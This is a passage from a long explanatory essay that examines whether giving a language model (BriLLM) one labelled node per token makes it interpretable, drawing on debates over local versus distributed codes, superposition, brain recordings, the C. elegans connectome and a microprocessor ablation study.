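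Some evidence from a transformer, GPT-2 Medium, suggests that an observer can't assume GeLU matters only at certain tokens and treat the rest of the model as linear. *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (2026) tested whether properties such as a token's frequency, part of speech and position could predict where the model needed nonlinear computation. Across several regressions, these properties explained at most 1.3% of the variance. BriLLM could give a different result, but nobody has tested it.

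Reading the hidden state can take work even in a linear network. Foerster and colleagues trained a 35-neuron network to track how deeply two types of brackets were nested. Each bracket had its own matrix from the start, but the raw numbers in the state weren't readable. The team had to search for a change of axes, a more general version of the 45-degree rotation, that turned the numbers into simple counters. They then found that the network used only 24 dimensions and that the other 11 had no noticeable effect. With the new axes, they could explain the whole computation, but this was a toy task, and the explanation required analysis beyond reading the labels.

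The linear design also has a cost, which depends on the size of the vocabulary. The table compares it with an LSTM, a standard recurrent network with gates. The scores are bits per token (lower is better), and a token here is one character or, in the last row, a pair of characters:

| Vocabulary and number of parameters | Input-switched network | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| 27 characters, about 80,000 | 1.92 | 1.85 |
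| 27 characters, about 1.3 million | 1.58 | 1.59 |
| 729 character pairs, about 1.3 million | 3.55 | 3.40 |

With 27 characters and enough parameters, making the network linear doesn't hurt its performance. With 729 tokens, the same number of parameters is spread across 27 times as many matrices, which the team suggests is why the network falls behind. They also tested larger models on a more varied collection of text, where their best network reached 1.36 bits per character, compared with 1.1 for the LSTM. It's unclear how well a linear version would do with BriLLM's 4,000 tokens, let alone with a matrix for each pair.

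A newer design is linear only in its last step. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) splits a transformer's final hidden state into contributions from known concepts, $\hat{k}$, contributions from unknown concepts, $\hat{u}$, and a remainder, $\varepsilon$. Since the output step is linear, the score for a token $y$ splits in the same way:

$$\text{score}(y) = W_y\hat{k} + W_y\hat{u} + W_y\varepsilon$$

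$W_y$ is the list of output weights for that token. This measures how much of each score the labelled concepts account for, though it doesn't explain how the transformer computed the hidden state. BriLLM has no comparable measure, so an observer can't tell whether its labels account for most of what matters in a prediction or very little.

### Tracing errors along labelled paths

The best reply on BriLLM's behalf is that labels can be useful without making everything readable. The design gives some support to Zhao and colleagues' claim of traceability. The edge from "than" to "taxation" acts only when "taxation" follows "than" in the text, or when "than" is the last token and "taxation" is a candidate. If someone changes that edge to fix the sentence about frogs' legs, no text without the word "than" can be affected. An ordinary transformer offers no such guarantee. (If the pair uses the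 shared default matrix, they would first have to give it its own copy.)

Finding what to repair is harder than limiting the effects of a repair. If BriLLM predicts "loan" after "river bank", the edge from "river" to "bank" may have produced the wrong signal, or the edge from "bank" to "loan" may have responded too strongly to a correct one. The labelled path narrows the observer's search to a few edges but doesn't show which one is at fault.

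An experiment could help locate the source of a wrong prediction, using the kind of replacement Csordás and colleagues made. Suppose the model wrongly predicts "loan" after "river bank" but correctly predicts "water" after "muddy bank". A researcher could run the first phrase and replace the signal at "bank" with the one from the second phrase. If the prediction changes to "water", the fault probably lies in how the signal reached "bank". If it doesn't, the fault is more likely in the edges leading out of "bank". BriLLM averages its signals, so the researcher would also need to replace the signal at "river" separately to see how much of the error comes from there.

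The researcher would then adjust the suspect edge and test the model on new texts that use it. To count as evidence for BriLLM's labels, the repair should correct more errors and spoil fewer good predictions than the same adjustment to a randomly chosen edge on the same path. It should also do better than a comparable repair to an ordinary recurrent network that predicts text equally well. If the repairs passed both comparisons on a few hundred errors, that would show the labelled paths are useful for debugging, even if nobody had interpreted any of the 32 numbers in the signal.

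## Theoretical arguments for and against one unit per concept

BriLLM uses two kinds of code. The code is local across its nodes, with one node per token, and probably distributed within the 32 numbers of the signal. Psychologists who build neural network models of reading and memory have argued since the 1980s about which kind is better. Most of them wanted to know which code stores more, learns faster or resembles the brain, so even a good argument for either code may have little bearing on whether an observer can interpret the network.

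### Capacity

With $n$ units that are each on or off, a local code can represent $n$ things and a distributed code can represent up to $2^n$, one for each pattern. BriLLM's 4,000 tokens would need 4,000 units in a local code but 12 in a distributed one, since $2^{12}$ is 4,096.

Hinton and colleagues made a less obvious version of this argument for things that vary continuously, such as the position of a dot. Suppose each unit responds to any dot within its own circular zone. If the zones are small and don't overlap, one active unit gives the dot's position, which is a local code. If the zones are large, each dot activates several units, and the combination gives its position. Larger zones sound sloppier, but they locate the dot more accurately, because a moving dot crosses more boundaries. For $n$ zones of radius $r$ in a space with $k$ dimensions,

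$$\text{accuracy} \propto n\,r^{k-1}$$

In six dimensions, doubling the radius of the zones makes the code 32 times as accurate. The accuracy of the local code grows only with the $k$-th root of the number of units $n$, so it would need 64 times as many units to become twice as accurate. Large zones work only when few dots are present at once. They suit tasks in which neighbouring dots should have similar effects, because neighbours activate nearly the same units.

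The gain in accuracy makes single units less informative. Someone who looks at one of the 12 binary units can rule out only about half the vocabulary, but someone who has the codebook and looks at all 12 can identify the token exactly. Capacity is therefore a reason not to expect readable single units in an efficient network, though the network's code as a whole may still be readable.

### Learning about gorillas from chimpanzees

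Hinton and colleagues illustrate generalisation with someone who learns that chimpanzees like onions and will then probably think it more likely that gorillas do too. A network can generalise in this way if its patterns for the two animals share a part.

In a small example with invented numbers, each ape activates two units, one for "ape" and one for its species. The network estimates whether an animal likes onions by adding the weights of the active units. All weights start at 0, and after each fact, training splits the correction equally between the active units. "Chimpanzees like onions" has a target of 1, so "ape" and "chimpanzee" each get a weight of 0.5. In the local version, each species activates only its own unit.

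| Latest fact learned | Estimate for gorillas, shared "ape" unit | Estimate for gorillas, one unit per species |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| chimpanzees like onions | 0.5 | 0 |
| gibbons don't | 0.25 | 0 |
| orangutans don't | 0.125 | 0 |

The local network never changes its estimate for gorillas, because none of the facts involves the "gorilla" unit. (The shared network has partly forgotten about chimpanzees by the last row, with an estimate of 0.625. If it goes over the three facts until it has them all right, its estimate for gorillas settles at 0.25.)

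A local network can generalise if it has more structure, such as links between units, but naming the nodes doesn't create those links. With a link of strength 0.5 from "gorilla" to "chimpanzee", activating the gorilla unit would half-activate the chimpanzee unit, and the estimate after the first fact would again be 0.5. Hinton and colleagues discuss networks of this kind and concede that they are hard to distinguish cleanly from distributed ones.

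BriLLM's labels don't let it generalize between similar words either. If BriLLM trains on "chimpanzees like onions", treating each word as one token, it adjusts the bias for "chimpanzees", the edge from "chimpanzees" to "like" and the edge from "like" to "onions". Predicting "onions" after "gorillas like" uses only the last of these, and so does predicting it after "accountants like". For the model to assign "onions" a higher probability after "gorillas like" than after "accountants like", the signal after "gorillas like" has to resemble the signal after "chimpanzees like". Training on other sentences about apes might well produce that resemblance, but it would be in the unlabelled signal rather than in the nodes.

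### Damage

Distributed networks also tend to keep working after losing a unit. Hinton and colleagues trained a small network to connect 20 written words with random "meanings", each a set of active units. It did this through 20 intermediate units, each of which took part in many words. With all units intact, the network got 99.9% of its answers right. Removing any one intermediate unit typically made several words slightly less reliable but never eliminated a word. In 10,000 tests with a unit missing, the network made 140 errors, and in 83 of those it produced the exact meaning of another word. If each word had its own unit, removing one would have eliminated that word and left the others unaffected.

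Localists reply that a network can keep spare copies of a unit. Page (2017) points out in *Localist models are compatible with information measures* that several units can represent the same face, so losing one needn't matter. Gale, Martin and Bowers (2018) found in *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?* that training under damage can favour local codes. They trained networks to sort patterns into ten classes and used dropout, which randomly switches off some of the middle-layer units at each step. Without dropout, an average of 18 units responded selectively to one class. With 90% dropout the average was 74, though with 20%, a more usual setting, it was slightly lower than with none. They suggest that spare local units are a good way to cope with noise, because if a fifth of the units are off, a distributed pattern always loses something, whereas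 a single local unit is intact four times out of five.

Both kinds of robustness make ablation harder to interpret, since removing one unit may change very little.

Hinton and colleagues also added noise to their network's connections, which cut its accuracy from 99.3% to 64.3%, and then retrained it on most of the words. Its accuracy on the words they had left out improved as well, even though the pairings of words and meanings were random. A code with a separate unit for each word wouldn't show this improvement. BriLLM's edges are specific to pairs of tokens, which limits how far the effects of any repair can spread, whether good or bad.

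### The localist case

Page (2000) argued in *Connectionist modelling in psychology: a localist manifesto* that psychologists had underestimated local codes. The position is more moderate than the title suggests, because a localist model, for Page, has local units for the things of interest but may have distributed codes elsewhere. Page (2017) specified that each familiar item must have at least one unit that responds more strongly to it than to anything else. That unit can also respond to other things, though less strongly. For example, Page's great-aunt looked like Page's grandmother, so a unit for the great-aunt would respond fairly strongly to a picture of the grandmother, but hardly at all to one of the wrestler Giant Haystacks.

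Jeffrey Bowers, a psychologist at Bristol, defended a similar view of the brain in *On the biological plausibility of grandmother cells* (2009). A grandmother cell is a neuron that stands for one particular person or thing. By Bowers's definition, such a neuron can respond to several things as long as it "codes for" only one. An observer who sees a great-aunt unit active therefore has to check whether another unit is more active before concluding that the great-aunt is present.

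In *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain* (2010), Plaut and McClelland reply that Bowers never defines "codes for". Their best guess is that the phrase refers to where the network keeps its knowledge, which in these models is in the connections. They illustrate this with McClelland and Rumelhart's 1981 interactive activation model of reading, which has units for pen strokes at the bottom, letters in each position in the middle, and words at the top. The model's knowledge that "time" is a word lies only in the connections between the "time" unit and the units for its four letters, so deleting the "time" unit removes that knowledge.

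The same model shows how a localist layer can sit on top of distributed ones. Its middle layer is local for letters but distributed for words, since "time" activates four letter units that are also used in other words. The word layer then condenses each pattern into one unit. When the model reads "blur", the unit for "blue" becomes partly active because the two words share three letters. The word units alone don't encode this similarity. Plaut and McClelland argue in *Stipulating Versus Discovering Representations*, their earlier reply to Page, that localist models in general generalise because of the distributed patterns that feed the local units, and that Page doesn't explain how a network would discover those patterns.

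Another commentary on the manifesto, *Localist representations and theoretical clarity* (2000), comes closest to the claim about BriLLM. It considers clarity the most important difference between localist and distributed networks, because processing in localist networks "can be transparent", while distributed networks normally can't be interpreted. The interactive activation model supports this, since a person can explain why the unit for "time" becomes the most active when the word's four letters are present. But they can do so because the model's designers chose its connections as well as its units, whereas Zhao and colleagues chose only BriLLM's units.

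Plaut and McClelland's main objection to Page is that theorists shouldn't decide in advance what units stand for. They would rather train a network and see which representations turn out to be useful. They doubt that meaningful units, or their convenience for modellers, give a brain any advantage. This is a good argument about brains, since evolution would not have favoured neurons for being easy for psychologists to read. It is much weaker against an engineered model designed to be convenient for the people studying it. Zhao and colleagues can reasonably give up some efficiency for that convenience, but they would still have to show that their model provides it.

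Networks sometimes learn local codes without being designed to use them. Plaut and McClelland expect nearly local codes when similar inputs need unrelated outputs, as in naming faces, and overlapping patterns when similar inputs need similar outputs, as in reading English aloud. Predicting the next token presumably involves both kinds of mapping. Gale and colleagues found that local units usually made up between 0 and 10% of the middle layer, and that far fewer emerged when the output layer already had one unit per class. They suspect that a network needs only a few local units and doesn't develop more if its design already includes some. Their networks were tiny and did a very different task, but if the result carries over, giving BriLLM a labelled node for every token may make the neurons that carry its signal less likely to each stand for one thing.

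### Holding two things in mind at once

The best theoretical argument for local codes is that they let a network hold several items at the same time without confusing them. In the earlier example of four animals, one unit meant "large" and the other "lives in water", so the horse was (1, 0), the herring (0, 1) and the whale (1, 1). If a network activates the patterns for the horse and the herring together, it gets (1, 1), the pattern for the whale. Psychologists call this blending the superposition catastrophe. With one unit per animal, the horse and the herring together give (0, 1, 1, 0), which can only mean that pair.

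In *Neural networks learn highly selective representations* (2014), Bowers and three colleagues tested whether the number of words a network has to remember at once affects how it learns to represent them. The network learned distributed codes when it had to remember one word at a time, and units that responded to a single word when it had to remember several at once, according to the University of Bristol's *Why do some neurons respond so selectively to words, objects and faces?* (2014).

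In their next study, *Why do some neurons in cortex respond to information*, Bowers, Vankov and colleagues (2015) tested whether such codes can cope with new words. They trained networks to repeat lists of three-sound words, drawn from 1,000 possible combinations. One network practised with 30 different words and the other with 300, until each could repeat six familiar words about half the time. The first then failed badly on unfamiliar words, while the second did very well. By examining the 200 units in the middle layer and removing them one by one, they found that the networks that generalised had learned local codes. Training can't dedicate a unit to a word it never includes, so the useful units presumably stood for reusable parts such as single sounds. If so, a network given a vocabulary of words worked better when its units stood for a smaller set of parts.

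A distributed code doesn't always lead to the catastrophe. Bowers and colleagues mention an earlier network, by Botvinick and Plaut, that used one to recall lists of familiar letters. Local units also don't prevent every confusion. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" activate the same word units, which don't indicate who bit whom. Hinton and colleagues solve this by using a separate group of units for each role, so that "dog" has one pattern as the biter and another as the bitten.

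BriLLM has local nodes but is still exposed to the catastrophe, because it predicts from the average of its signals rather than from a set of active nodes. In the two-neuron example with "dog" and "love", the signals (2, 1) and (2, 2) averaged to (2, 1.5). The signals (1, 1) and (3, 2) have the same average, so the final step can't distinguish the two histories. The position codes and 32 dimensions make an exact coincidence unlikely, and training may push the signals apart. But anyone trying to read the averaged signal still faces the blending problem that local units are supposed to solve.

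### Five features in two neurons

Blending does little harm if the overlapping items are seldom present together, and the modern theory of superposition depends on this. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) built a network so small that they could inspect everything it did, and tested whether it would store more features than it has neurons.

The input $x$ is a list of $n$ numbers, one per feature. The network squeezes them into $m$ neurons, with $m$ smaller than $n$, and then tries to reconstruct the list:

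$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

Each column of the matrix $W$ is the direction that represents one feature among the neurons. $W^\top$ is the same matrix with rows and columns swapped, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimizes the squared errors, weighted by the importance $I_i$ of each feature:

$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2$$

The researchers also set the sparsity $S$, the probability that a feature is zero in a given input. Otherwise its value is a random number between 0 and 1. With five features and two neurons, the result depends on $S$. The last column follows from the set-up by ordinary probability:

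| Sparsity | What the trained network stores | Inputs with two or more features active |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | the two most important features, at right angles | 100% |
| 80% | the four most important, as two pairs of opposite directions | 26% |
| 90% | all five, as the corners of a pentagon | 8% |

The pentagon is easy to check by hand if we give every direction a length of 1. Neighbouring corners are 72 degrees apart and the others 144 degrees. If only feature 1 is active, with a value of 1, then multiplying by $W$ and $W^\top$ gives

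$$(1,\ 0.31,\ -0.81,\ -0.81,\ 0.31)$$

The network gives small positive values to features 2 and 5, which are absent from the input. A bias of −0.31 cancels them, ReLU sets the negative numbers to zero, and the output is (0.69, 0, 0, 0, 0). The right feature is active, though a bit weak. Without ReLU, the network can't remove these errors, and a purely linear version stores only the two most important features, however sparse the features are.

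Suppose features 1 and 3 are both active. The same steps give (0, 0.31, 0, 0, 0), so the network misses both features and instead outputs feature 2, whose direction lies between them. This is the same error as in the horse and herring example. At 90% sparsity such errors are tolerable because most inputs contain at most one feature.

Elhage and colleagues proposed superposition as an explanation for polysemantic neurons in large models, but warned that it was "very unclear" what carries over from the toy model. Researchers challenged that explanation in 2026. Even in theory, polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that rotating directions that don't overlap also produces them, as in the example where the two senses of "bank" are rotated by 45 degrees.

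If the theory is right, reading single neurons is unlikely to work, but reading directions still might. Someone who knows the five directions can usually decode the pentagon, although neither neuron means anything alone. However, the number of possible combinations grows quickly. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) counts the patterns for $n$ features of which at most $k$ are active. With 100 features and up to four active at once, there are about 4.1 million. BriLLM's 32-number signal could in principle carry a code like that, and 32 neuron labels wouldn't be enough to describe it.

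Elhage and colleagues' working definition of a feature is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. On this view, training would produce a network with one unit per feature if neurons were plentiful. A designer could try to build such a network directly, but would need to know the features, and a vocabulary of fixed word nodes is only a guess at what they are.

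### Who decides what gets a node

Words often don't correspond to single concepts. Many words have more than one meaning, as "bank" does, and many concepts have no word of their own. "The day after tomorrow" takes four words in English but one in German, *übermorgen*. In BriLLM's Chinese model, whose tokens are mostly single characters, the units are often smaller than words. The word for "thing", 东西, consists of the characters for "east" and "west", so the model processes it through two nodes whose usual meanings are unrelated to the word's.

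An obvious remedy is to give each sense its own node. With three senses per token, the network would have three times as many nodes and nine times as many possible edges. Separate nodes also create a problem for the observer, because the text contains only "bank", not "bank, financial", and something has to choose the node. A separate program that did this would need interpreting too, and if the network did it, the most interesting part of the computation would happen before the labelled node became active.

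The list of a word's senses has no natural end. "She walked into the bank" is about a building, and "the bank raised its rates" is about a company. Plaut and McClelland make this point in their 2010 reply with the example of toast, which varies in the bread, the toasting and what is on top. Wherever the designer stops dividing, a single unit will cover some distinction that matters in some context. If the designer gives every slice of toast its own unit, recognizing a new slice depends on many old units together, which is a distributed code. In *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells*, Bowers answers part of this by restricting the theory to familiar items, and says no one ever proposed single neurons for novel thoughts. That is a reasonable limit for a theory of the brain, but most sentences a language model reads are new to it, and fixed labels don't explain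 the new part.

A network can also extend its own list of meanings. Diederich (2025), in *Localist LLMs with Recruitment Learning*, accepts that fixing every meaning in advance requires complete knowledge of the subject and risks a list that is too fine or too coarse. The proposed method adds a new block when the existing ones leave the model's attention too spread out, provided that the improvement exceeds the penalty for adding the block by a threshold $\theta$. For texts of 1,000 tokens, Diederich's upper limit on the number of additions is 70 with a threshold of 0.1 and 691 with a threshold of 0.01, so the designer still influences the length of the list by choosing the threshold. Plaut and McClelland had a similar complaint about an older method, in which a "vigilance" setting determines how different an item must be to get a new unit. In their experience, this setting needed very careful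 tuning, often to suit the particular training data.

A recruited block also starts without a label. Diederich's program finds it by grouping tokens that the model handles poorly, and someone then has to work out what those tokens have in common. These blocks therefore lack the one thing that fixed nodes guaranteed, which is a label that nobody has to infer.

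## What recordings from brains show about fixed places for meaning

Zhao and colleagues based BriLLM on the idea that each region of the cortex encodes particular meanings. The brain supports their claim about interpretability only if it keeps meanings in fixed places and knowing those places explains how it gets from one thought to the next. Recordings from people show how far meanings have fixed places. How much the places explain is easier to study in a worm and a computer chip, because researchers have a complete list of their parts.

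### Maps of meaning from a brain scanner

Zhao and colleagues rely on a study by Huth, de Heer and colleagues (2016), *Natural speech reveals the semantic maps that tile human cerebral cortex*, in which seven people listened to more than two hours of autobiographical stories from a radio show while their brains were scanned with fMRI. fMRI detects changes in blood oxygen that follow the activity of neurons. In this study, it took a reading every two seconds from each voxel, a block of about 2.2 by 2.2 by 4.1 millimetres. Each reading from the cortex therefore combines the activity of hundreds of thousands of neurons over two seconds, in which a storyteller can say several words.

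To represent meaning, the researchers gave each word a list of 985 numbers. Each number reflected how often the word appeared within 15 words of one common word, such as "above", "worry" or "mother", in a large collection of text. Related words get similar lists. The correlation between the lists for "month" and "week" is 0.74, while for "month" and "tall" it is −0.22. The researchers then looked for the weights that best predicted each voxel's activity from these lists. Leaving out the delay in blood flow and the corrections for speech sounds, the model for a voxel $v$ is

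$$\text{response}_v = \sum_{j=1}^{985} \beta_{v,j}\,x_j$$

where $x_j$ is the $j$-th number for the word and $\beta_{v,j}$ is the voxel's weight for it. The fitted models also predicted responses to a new ten-minute story in many parts of the frontal, temporal and parietal cortex.

The weights varied between voxels along about four dimensions that the participants shared. The main one separated words about people and social life from words about places, numbers and physical sensations, but the third and fourth were hard to interpret. The team also sorted the words into 12 categories, which they labeled by hand with names such as "tactile", "violent" and "social". Their atlas divided the left hemisphere into 77 areas and the right into 63, most of which responded to groups of related concepts. The layout was similar in all seven people. They had all grown up in Western industrial societies,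 though, so shared experience might explain some of the similarity.

This supports part of Zhao and colleagues' view, since different regions do respond to different kinds of meaning. But 140 areas are too few for each of the 10,470 words in the analysis to have its own, and one kind of meaning can have several areas. Social concepts, for example, have areas in both the parietal and frontal cortex. The model also predicts similar responses to similar words in most voxels. A commentary in Discover magazine suggested that the method might distinguish thoughts of "child" from thoughts of "yellow", but would have much more trouble with "blue" and "yellow".

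The study's model of meaning is a distributed code, because each word has its own pattern of values across the same 985 features. Those values stay the same wherever the word appears. "Bank" has the same values in a story about fishing as in one about a mortgage, so the study could not detect whether the brain responds to the two uses differently. It therefore can't show that a word's place has the same meaning in every context, as BriLLM's static semantic mapping assumes.

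### Neurons that respond to one person

Each concept could still have its own place inside a voxel, too small for fMRI to detect. Researchers can look for such places in patients with severe epilepsy, because surgeons sometimes implant electrodes to find the source of their seizures, and some of these electrodes can record single neurons. *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues, 2005) reported neurons in the medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory, that responded to very different pictures of the same thing. The most famous one responded to seven pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston but not to 80 pictures of other celebrities, animals and places, according to *Perceptual and contextual awareness*. Some of the neurons in the 2005 study also responded to the written name of the person or thing. Researchers later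 found that spoken names could activate such neurons too, and called them concept cells.

Concept cells are the closest thing in the brain to BriLLM's nodes, but many of them respond to more than one concept. *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition* recounts that the Aniston neuron also responded to Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in *Friends*, but not to a picture of Aniston with Brad Pitt. Even papers that argue for local codes report similar cases. *A theory of the brain* describes a neuron that responded to both the Eiffel Tower and the Tower of Pisa, and *An extension of the localist representation theory* describes one that responded to Oprah Winfrey and, less strongly, to Whoopi Goldberg. Localists can accept the weaker response to Goldberg, which resembles the great-aunt unit's response to Page's grandmother.

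It's hard to tell how many concepts a neuron serves, because nobody can show a patient everything they know. Suppose a patient can recognise 10,000 things and a neuron responds to 50 of them. The chance that it stays silent through 80 randomly chosen pictures is

$$\left(1 - \frac{50}{10{,}000}\right)^{80} \approx 0.67$$

A neuron that responds to 300 things still has about a 9% chance of staying silent all eighty times. Eighty failures to respond therefore rule out a neuron that responds to a large share of what the patient knows, but not one that responds to dozens of things. Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and overlook a concept cell. *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* identified 314 neurons that each responded to exactly one picture, and 86 of these also responded to the matching written name. It notes that any of the unresponsive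 neurons might have turned out to be a concept cell if the patient had seen the right picture.

A concept cell's response also depends on what the patient is doing. Bausch, Niediek and colleagues (2021), in *Concept neurons in the human medial temporal lobe flexibly represent abstract relations*, studied 61 concept cells while patients compared pictures. Of these, 33 also responded, after a delay, to a picture of something else, but only when the patient had to compare it with the neuron's preferred concept. An observer therefore can't tell from the neuron whether the patient is seeing Aniston or comparing someone else with her, though one could say the neuron's label still holds, since the patient was presumably thinking of the preferred concept.

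Neuroscientists say that a neuron has mixed selectivity when its response depends on a combination of things, such as a picture and a task. These neurons are awkward to label, but a brain has good reason to use them. Suppose it has to judge whether two pictures show the same person, and one neuron is on ($a = 1$) when the first picture shows Aniston and another ($b = 1$) when the second does. Otherwise the pictures show Kudrow. No weighted sum of $a$ and $b$ can be high for both matching pairs and low for both mismatched ones, because the scores for (1, 1) and (0, 0) always add up to the same total as those for (1, 0) and (0, 1). If a third neuron is active only when both pictures show Aniston, a weighted sum is enough:

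$$\text{same} = 1 - a - b + 2ab$$

This is 1 for a match and 0 for a mismatch. The mixed neuron makes the next step easier for the brain, even though its activity no longer corresponds to a single picture.

### Neurons that track grammar and meaning

Jing Cai and colleagues at Massachusetts General Hospital published a study in *Nature* in June 2026 that comes closer to what a language model does. They recorded neurons in the frontal and temporal cortex of eight epilepsy patients during ordinary conversation, according to *Researchers discover single-cell brain activity that underlies human speech* (2026), a press release from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded the work. Dolan (2026) reports in *Neuroscience breakthrough uses AI to uncover the cellular building blocks* that the recordings covered 579 neurons over 14 sessions, in which the patients spoke 10,460 words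 in 1,895 sentences. The team used language software to label each word's grammar and meaning, then looked for neurons whose activity before the patient spoke matched the labels.

| What the neuron's activity tracked | Share of neurons | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, such as noun or verb | 9.2% | 53 |
| How deeply the word is nested in the sentence | 16% | 93 |
| The word's grammatical relations, such as subject or object | 10% | 58 |
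| Both grammar and meaning | 2% | 12 |

(The numbers of neurons follow from the shares. The 9.2% is from 季 (2026), in *大脑如何构建句子？*, a Chinese news report, and the other shares are from Dolan.)

Most properties in the table apply to thousands of words, so a neuron that tracks nouns can't identify "bank". Cai told Dolan that single neurons "don't simply respond to individual words" and instead represent grammar, meaning and sentence structure together. Their activity also depended on up to five preceding words. When the researchers swapped in unrelated sentences or meaningless words, their models could no longer predict the neurons' activity.

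季 takes the study to confirm that the brain separates grammar from meaning. The 2% figure is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because few neurons would track both even if the brain assigned the two jobs independently. If a quarter of neurons tracked grammar and a tenth tracked meaning, chance would put 2.5% in both groups. The study is also correlational. The researchers matched activity to speech but didn't switch neurons on or off to see whether the patient's next word changed, so the results may help label the neurons but don't establish what they do.

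Cai's team compared each neuron with the combined electrical activity of the surrounding tissue, and Dolan reports that the two often tracked different properties of language. A correct label for a patch of cortex, such as one from Huth and colleagues' maps, can thus be wrong for a neuron within it. *Top-down semantic predictions align phonetic neuronal dynamics in human superior temporal gyrus* reports a similar result from tiny electrode arrays in three people. Groups of neurons in one small patch carried information about both speech sounds and word meanings in distributed form, while the nearest electrodes on the brain's surface detected no effect.

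Recordings from listeners conflict more directly with fixed word nodes. *Semantic encoding during language comprehension at single-cell resolution* reports neurons in the left prefrontal cortex that responded selectively to particular word meanings. Their responses to a word changed with its meaning in the sentence. Katlowitz, Belanger and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic contextualization in the human hippocampus*, likewise found that responses in the hippocampus, part of the medial temporal lobe, to a word reflect the words before it. BriLLM uses the same node for both senses of "bank", and only the signal passing through it can differ. The recorded neurons that an observer would want to label are themselves sensitive to context.

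### A worm with named neurons and a wiring map

Biologists have named all 302 neurons in the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, can find the same neuron in different worms, and have mapped the connections. If naming the neurons and mapping their connections were enough to explain a nervous system, this worm should be the easiest place to show it.

In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) tested how well the map predicts the movement of signals. They bred worms whose neurons they could activate with light and observe under a microscope. In 113 worms, they activated one neuron at a time and watched how the others responded. They measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of the possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 pairs, or 6%, activating one neuron reliably changed the activity of the other, either directly or through neurons in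 between. Directly connected pairs were more likely to show this effect, but the team classified a large fraction of them as having no functional connection.

They also simulated the worm's nervous system from the map, estimating the strength of connections from the number of synapses (the contact points between neurons) and using gene activity to guess whether each connection excites or inhibits. Pairs with large predicted responses did tend to have larger measured ones. Over all pairs, though, the fit was very poor, with an $R^2$ below 0:

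$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum(\text{measured} - \text{predicted})^2}{\sum(\text{measured} - \text{average})^2}$$

A perfect prediction scores 1. A score below 0 means that guessing the average response for every pair would have produced smaller errors than the simulation did.

Randi and colleagues give two main reasons. A wiring map often doesn't show a connection's strength or even whether it excites or inhibits. The neuron AFD, for instance, has the machinery to inhibit its neighbour AIY with one chemical, but excites it overall by releasing others. Neurons can also send signals outside the wiring by releasing chemicals that drift to other cells. A neuron called RID has few outgoing connections, all of them weak, yet many neurons responded when the team activated it. Three types of neuron that responded strongly to RID in ordinary worms responded weakly or not at all in mutants that can't release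 these chemicals normally.

*Bridging the gap between the connectome and whole-brain activity in C. elegans* supports a more optimistic view of the map. Its model allows connections only where the map has synapses, but learns their strengths from recordings like those of Randi and colleagues. Its predictions for new worms were 92% as good as possible, given how reproducible the responses were. Scrambling the map made the predictions much worse, and adding connections that aren't on the map didn't improve them. This is good evidence that the wiring matters a great deal. It doesn't show that signals outside the wiring are unimportant, since a fitted model can sometimes reproduce a response by a different route from the one the worm uses. The model also needed the recordings, so the names and the map weren't enough by themselves.

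BriLLM is easier to observe in this respect, because the model file contains the exact strength of every connection and no signal travels outside the edges. But a fixed identity can mislead even when the measurements are good. Biologists had expected the neuron AVJ to help with forward movement after egg-laying. When Randi and colleagues activated it, they saw a response in AVD, a neuron associated with moving backwards, and concluded that AVJ has a role in backward movement too. Atanas, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Brain-wide representations of behavior spanning multiple timescales and states in C. elegans*, found that some identified neurons change which aspects of behaviour they encode as the worm's state changes, even though their names stay the same.

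### A chip with every connection known

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested whether common methods from neuroscience would lead to the same understanding of a chip that engineers already have, which is complete. They simulated the MOS 6502, a processor used in the Apple I and early Atari consoles, as it started up *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. The simulation covered all 3,510 of the chip's transistors (tiny electronic switches), so no information was missing.

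Removing transistors one at a time made no difference in 1,565 cases and stopped all three games in 1,560. The other 385 removals stopped only one or two games. These transistors perform simple operations, such as parts of addition, that aren't specific to any game, so it would be a mistake to call some of them "Donkey Kong transistors". Suppose that one game needs to compute 1 + 1, while another needs only 1 + 0. Removing the transistor that carries the 1 would stop only the first game. Labeling it a "first game" transistor would fit these results but misdescribe what it does, and someone relying on that label would not predict that removing it also stops a third game that needs to carry.

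Labels based on activity did no better. Jonas and Kording found a few transistors whose activity was strongly related to the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, much as a neuron in the eye might respond to light, but none of those they examined had a direct role in setting it. They also looked for patterns across all the transistors and recovered some real signals, including the chip's clock, but these didn't explain how the chip processes information.

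Engineers have names for the parts of the chip, such as registers, which hold numbers, and the arithmetic unit, which adds them. Jonas and Kording stress that engineers also know how each part's outputs depend on its inputs. An engineer who reads "adder" can work out that inputs of 2 and 3 will give 5. The name "bank" on a BriLLM node comes with no such rule. A good label may also belong to a group of parts rather than a single one, since an adder on the chip consists of many transistors and none of them adds two numbers alone.

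Jonas and Kording acknowledge that a processor is very different from a brain, and they simulated only the start of each game. They think removing transistors would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single operation. Ablation in BriLLM has a similar limitation. Removing the "bank" node would disturb every text that contains the word, because the signal has to pass through that node, and would reveal little about what the node does. A narrower experiment, such as replacing only the signal at "bank", would reveal more.

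## Training experiments that build meanings into units

An engineer can rely on the label "adder" because someone designed that part of the chip to add. Nobody designs a language model's weights one by one, but researchers can choose an architecture or training method that makes its units more likely to have clear meanings. Several groups have tried this and compared the result with an ordinary model, so their experiments also show how much capability a model loses when it is trained this way.

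### Making neurons compete

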